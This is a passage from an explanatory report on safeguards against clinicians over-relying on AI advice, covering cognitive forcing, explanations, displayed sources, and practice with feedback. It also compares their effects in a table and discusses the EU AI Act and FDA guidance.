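Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the advice was right. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient in about 72% of cases if they saw its suggestion immediately, compared with 67% under forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same criticism of the experiment, that forcing also lowered reliance on correct suggestions.

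A is then about 19 points and B about 5 in the inequality above, so forcing helps only if the AI is right less than roughly 80% of the time. These are estimates from rounded averages, and doctors might respond differently. Still, the estimates suggest forcing suits a mediocre system better than a very good one.

Forcing designs can also annoy people. Participants rated them as more complex than the immediate display (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the advice was wrong, participants tended to do worst with the designs they trusted and liked most, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose a safeguard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and adds that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

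Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, partial answers that users had to complete themselves reduced reliance on wrong answers, but less than complete worked solutions did. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

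### Explanations

If a system explains its answer, a user may be able to spot a bad reason. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure, a task similar to the one in the group's 2025 study of withheld predictions. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one. Half also saw images marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

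| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | Change with explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This was a fair test of explanations because they exposed the model's flaw. The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit, but the explanations clearly did not restore the clinicians' original accuracy.

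*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding similar marked images as an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. In Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, made no difference in 6 and reduced it in 2.

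*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* offers a reason for these mixed results. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier than doing the task alone. Five experiments with 731 people support this account. A clinician can see from a marked area on an X-ray which part of the image the model used, but still has to work out whether that part shows pneumonia.

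Advice might be easier to check when it comes with step-by-step reasoning. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, such advice raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over a single answer without reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. Their figures support this when reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a single answer. Radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it did not.

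Radiologists did better when they saw the model's reasoning than when they saw a single answer, partly because they followed right advice more often, in 91% to 94% of cases instead of 81% to 90%. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, on 16 cases instead of 15. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning among cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, but a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it.

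### Showing the evidence

A system can also show its sources, so that users can judge the question for themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, its certainty and, in some conditions, a written explanation. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used to reach its verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

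Most people named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or gave an explanation. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less turned to the documents. If this holds elsewhere, people who are more likely to accept wrong advice are also less likely to check the documents that could show it is wrong.

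Putting the documents on the same screen probably matters. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people opened at least one linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. In an early version of their own experiment, which asked whether each claim was true, some people read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. Reading that closely might be the best protection from wrong advice, but it saves no time.

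A feature that people call useful may not help them reject an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. They also rated whether the sources supported the answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, the doctor switched to the wrong answer about 35% of the time. All the doctors saw sources, so the study cannot show whether they would have switched more often without them.

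### Training and practice

General teaching about AI has had poor results so far. The doctors in both of Qazi and colleagues' trials had taken courses on using language models. In the second trial, the additional signals still improved their performance, so the courses had left room for improvement, although neither trial had an untrained group for comparison. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it, and knowing more about AI either made no difference to their decisions or was associated with worse ones.

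Practice with feedback has worked better, but mainly in laboratory studies. Li and Steyvers' participants learned within 50 trials to correct for an overconfident AI because after each trial they found out whether the AI had been right. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review gave clinicians feedback on their performance. Medical schools are starting to experiment. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's limits with diagnostic practice using a chatbot.

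A hospital could have doctors practice on its own past cases, where it already knows the diagnosis and no patient is at risk. Including extra cases with wrong advice would save time. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, a doctor needs about 200 ordinary cases to see 20 errors, but only 40 if the advice is wrong in half of them. Even 20 errors give only a rough estimate of over-reliance. A doctor who follows the wrong advice in 7 of those 20 cases has an over-reliance rate of 35%, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

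Training could lead doctors to expect errors half the time and start rejecting good advice. Trainers should therefore tell them the system's real error rate and score them on accepting good advice as well as rejecting bad advice.

### Comparing the safeguards

The table shows the results for each safeguard that researchers have compared with a simpler alternative or measured before and after practice. The effect sizes are not directly comparable because the studies used different tasks and measures.

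| Safeguard | When the advice is wrong | When the advice is right | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and coloured signal | 7.6 points higher over right and wrong advice together | Included at left | Probably seconds to read |
| Conformal set instead of a fixed list | More accurate overall on three tasks | Included at left | Fastest option on two of three tasks |
| Five diagnoses instead of one | First answer followed in 63–80% of cases instead of 25–31% | Followed in 75–88% instead of 81–90% | 209 words to read instead of 63 |
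| Judging first instead of second | 3.0 points lower overall, possibly by chance | Included at left | About 1 minute more per case |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% accuracy instead of 8% | About 67% instead of 72% | 30 seconds in the waiting version |
| Marked X-ray | 2.3 points higher with a biased model, possibly by chance | 1.5 points higher with a standard model | An extra image to read |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Followed in 30% of cases instead of 25–31% | Followed in 91–94% instead of 81–90% | 189 words to read instead of 63 |
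| Practice with feedback | Accuracy in judging an overconfident AI rose from 55% to 87% | Included at left | One session of 50 short trials |

Only cognitive forcing has clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice in a test that measured that harm separately, but it also made people less accurate when the advice was right. The coloured signal is more promising for doctors because, if it is accurate enough, it can avoid interfering with most good advice. It needs a trial that uses a model's own errors at their usual frequency and reports the results for right and wrong advice separately.

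### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls automation bias. This requirement will cover many AI systems in medical devices, but it does not apply to them yet. It was originally due to take effect for these systems in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

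In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in non-binding guidance. In the 2022 version, the FDA cited automation bias as a concern and treated software that gave one specific answer more strictly than software that listed options. In January 2026 it relaxed this position, saying it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

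Spitzer and colleagues' results give the change some support, since their radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came in a list. The independent-review condition is harder to defend as a safeguard on its own, because Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could see that the biased model was using irrelevant features and were still misled. Regulators could instead ask developers to test their software with typical users on cases that include known errors, and to report how often those users accept right advice and reject wrong advice.
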